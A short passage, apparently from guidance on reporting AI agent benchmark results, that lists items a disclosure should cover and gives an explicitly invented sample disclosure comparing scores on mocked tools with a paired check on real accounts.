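- the harness, and whether the grader checks the final text, the calls or the stored data
- the number of runs per task and the variation between them
- the results of the paired runs, or a statement that there were none

For case A, a disclosure might read as follows. All its details are invented.

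```
Score on mocks:       82% of 500 tasks, one run each
Mail and calendar:    stateful fakes, checked against real
                      replies captured in September 2026
Web search:           recordings from September 2026;
                      4% of calls had no recording and
                      returned an error
Known differences:    no rate limits or delays
Grader:               final state of mail and calendar
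Paired check:         60 random tasks on test accounts;
                      39 passed both ways, 10 only on mocks,
                      2 only on real tools, 9 on neither
Estimated real score: 68.7% (95% interval 57% to 80%)
```
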